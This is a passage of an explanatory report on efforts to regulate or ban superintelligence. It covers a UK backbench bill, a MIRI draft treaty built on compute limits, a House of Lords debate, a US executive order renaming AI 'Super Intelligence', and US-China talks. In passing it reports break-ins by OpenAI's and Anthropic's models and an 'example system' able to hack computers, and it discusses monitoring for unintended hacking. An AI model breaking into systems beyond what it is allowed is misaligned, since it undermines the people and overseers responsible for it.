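It is limited because Britain can switch off only the data centres on its own territory. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

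### The government's position and the bill's chances

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, but by December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill (LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025)). That month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that superintelligence was uncertain but its possible development "must be taken seriously", and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on gathering evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, another minister cited the institute again and a planned bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

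The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer increased the pressure on the government but did not persuade it to support a ban. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower national security measures. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

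Without government support, the bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee the bill time for debate. The Commons scheduled its second reading for Friday 13 November 2026. On the Fridays set aside for such bills, a single MP can block an undebated one by calling out "object". MPs often use these bills to draw attention to an issue, and ControlAI has done that well. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits a team of about three full-time policy advisers with persuading 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement calling for binding regulation.

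Burnham has since moved closer to the campaign's view of the danger. On 30 November, he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI might develop itself with little human involvement (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four safeguards, none of which depends on a definition of superintelligence: human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. He wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027.

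## Superintelligence in treaty proposals and in US executive documents

Burnham wants other governments to agree on AI safety, but some campaigners and researchers want them to go further and ban superintelligence worldwide, meaning a kind of machine that nobody has built yet. The US government has officially used "superintelligence" for all AI, including spam filters, since September 2026.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

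On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). Tens of thousands of others have also signed.

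The two conditions are independent. Even if researchers proved that people could control a superintelligence, the ban would remain until the public wanted one built, and people might still object for fear of losing their jobs.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition or who decides whether it has been met. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own poll found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. A government that wanted to lift the ban would have to choose a poll question and decide what percentage counted as "strong". This vagueness does no harm in a petition and probably helped get both Hinton and Bannon to sign, but a treaty would need more detail.

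### A draft treaty that limits computing

A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, provided a full draft agreement. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not test a system for this ability, and conclusive proof would come too late to prevent the harm.

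The draft therefore hardly uses its definition. If a developer exceeds the agreement's training limits without permission, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, even if the resulting model is mediocre.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do. But the agreement has to stop dangerous systems before they exist, when nobody can confidently predict their abilities. The draft therefore measures computing instead, as the American state laws do. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to agree on what made a test too large.

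| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model older than the agreement | Ban |

The ban on new training starts at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. Under the draft, exceeding the limit is itself the violation, so DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. So would a harmless medical model of the same size, unless the agreement's technical body granted an exception. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit would ban some harmless models because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system.

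### Finding the chips and restricting research

The training limits would be hard to enforce if governments did not know where the chips were. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would also update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

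The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Since neither government would trust the other's register, both would also use their intelligence agencies, power-consumption data and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If sanctions failed to stop a project, the parties could act directly to disrupt it.

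The most contentious part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, developers could match the example system, which took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, within the 10^24 limit after about four years. After a little over eight years, they could do it with less than 10^22 FLOP, without inspectors. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The draft would therefore stop research that leads to more capable general models, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

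A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas don't show up in electricity records the way large data centres do. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview them. That plan is weaker now than it was in 2025, because watching researchers will reveal less of the research if AI models do a growing share of it, as Anthropic reports. The draft lets existing models keep running, and Scher and colleagues concede that controlling how people use them would require more invasive measures.

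### The example system under the draft

If the agreement had already been in force, it would have prohibited the developer from training the example system, because the system's training compute is 80 times the limit. Training it in secret would also have been very difficult, because finishing in 80 days takes about 29,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

If the system predated the agreement, the firm could probably keep using it in a monitored data centre but could not improve it much. The limit on further training is 1/800 of the computing the firm has already used. Adding a memory using another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 250 times that limit. The firm would also have to stop using the system for research on more capable AI, even if it never released the system.

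None of these results depends on the system's ability to break into computers or requires anyone to decide whether it is superintelligent, which it clearly isn't under the draft's definition.

### The House of Lords debate

On 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. His best argument came from embryo research (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Warnock's committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only two days. He argued that Parliament could likewise set a limit on AI before anyone was able to reach it. The comparison supports acting early, but a 14-day limit is easy to measure, and superintelligence has no such obvious threshold.

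Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, criticized the government's preference for regulating how people use AI. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator", he said, at least not sector by sector. He also cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and claimed that every country had signed it within two years. The treaty did not reach universal membership until 2009, but it bound most of the main producers of the banned chemicals much sooner. An agreement about AI chips might also work with only the main producers at first.

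Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the strongest speech against a moratorium. He argued that North Korea built nuclear weapons even though they need huge facilities that other countries can see, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. He also thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so he worried more about a one-sided moratorium than about development in the West.

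Markham is right that treaties do not stop everyone. But Hunt asked for an international moratorium, not a one-sided one, and a small terrorist group could not quietly obtain 29,000 specialised chips. Markham's objection would be much stronger if better methods made such large clusters unnecessary, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He argued that general AI was still at the lowest of Google DeepMind's levels, and suggested that the government consult on giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test companies' models.

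The minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered no plan for a moratorium. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She also argued that Britain's security depends on being competitive in AI. Her reply did not answer Clement-Jones, who had just explained why regulation at the point of use would fail.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, wanted a moratorium but thought it impossible while Trump was president. This was the most practical objection, and it gained support in November, when Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By then, however, he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

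### How "super intelligence" became the official US name for AI

Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). On 29 September, he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Agencies do not have to change older regulations or contracts.

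The order gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a definition that dates from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Both a spam filter and the example system therefore count as Super Intelligence under the order. This classification creates no obligations for their owners, because the order places no duty on private companies.

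Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a term of art. According to The Week, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called such names "just marketing". His description seems fair, since the order changed the name but not what it covers.

Federal agencies have adopted the term "superintelligence" unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it was switching to the term (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on 6 December that some agencies still used "AI".

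VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, now uses "SI" for AI of every kind. Its article on the Shenzhen summit also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who uses "superintelligence" for something a thousand times smarter than people. Readers have to infer from context which meaning applies.

Trump has tried to get people outside the government to use the term. In October, he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November, he said the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* noted that he did not say who would have to use it.

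### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's commitments concern "frontier models", so they do not depend on the meaning of superintelligence.

The law firm Arnold & Porter describes four layers of supervision in the accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone. Like the Illinois law, the accord has the auditor check whether the company's system works as intended, so the company can still set standards that are too weak.

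The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. But a company that signs it and then ignores it could face a claim for deceptive practices and, if publicly traded, could also be accused of misleading investors. The accord recommends the same controls for every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The example system's developer has not signed the accord, so it has made no commitment under it. Following this recommendation would have required the developer to check for unintended hacking during the system's three months of internal use.

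On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. An announcement cannot give the force new legal powers over companies, so the force has to rely on powers the executive branch already has.

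### One dialogue with two names

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, called them "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)". It referred to a "next round" in November, presumably because the two sides had already discussed AI at trade talks in September.

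The White House also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even if Xi did agree, Chinese state media have not adopted the term.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Earlier that month, Bessent had said the dialogue should let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general: Xi said the countries should ensure that AI always remains under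 human control.

The broad American meaning of "SI" is more useful for a rule about weapons, because even a simple program could start a war by mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. But the understanding has no inspectors, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it, so neither country can point to an agreed text if they later disagree about what it covers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

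### What the new name means for later laws

Only Congress can change a definition in a statute, so the order has no effect on existing laws. It also doesn't affect the bills that would ban superintelligence, because they contain their own definitions of the term, and a definition in a statute overrides any other meaning, including the president's.

A law that used the term without defining it would be ambiguous. Suppose Congress required every agency to report each year on its use of "super intelligence". An agency would have to list every spam filter under the order's definition, but could report nothing under Bostrom's. Both readings make some sense, and a court would have to choose between them.

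If Congress passed a criminal ban on superintelligence, defendants could cite the government's own documents as evidence that the word has no settled meaning. This would help them argue that the law was too vague to enforce, even though no sensible judge would read it as outlawing spam filters.

A treaty written in English and Chinese would raise the same problem. Both texts would normally be equally authoritative, and if the English said "super intelligence" where the Chinese used the ordinary term for AI, lawyers would start by presuming that the two terms meant the same thing. That presumption would work well in an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But in a treaty banning superintelligence, it could extend the ban to all AI unless the treaty defined the term.

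The order could eventually lead to a new statutory definition. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one to the president, along with any changes needed in laws that now say "artificial intelligence". The proposal must reflect the abilities the order praises, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity, which no inspector could measure. If Congress replaced the old definition with a narrow one based on these abilities, a basic program for ranking job applicants might no longer fall under laws written to cover it.
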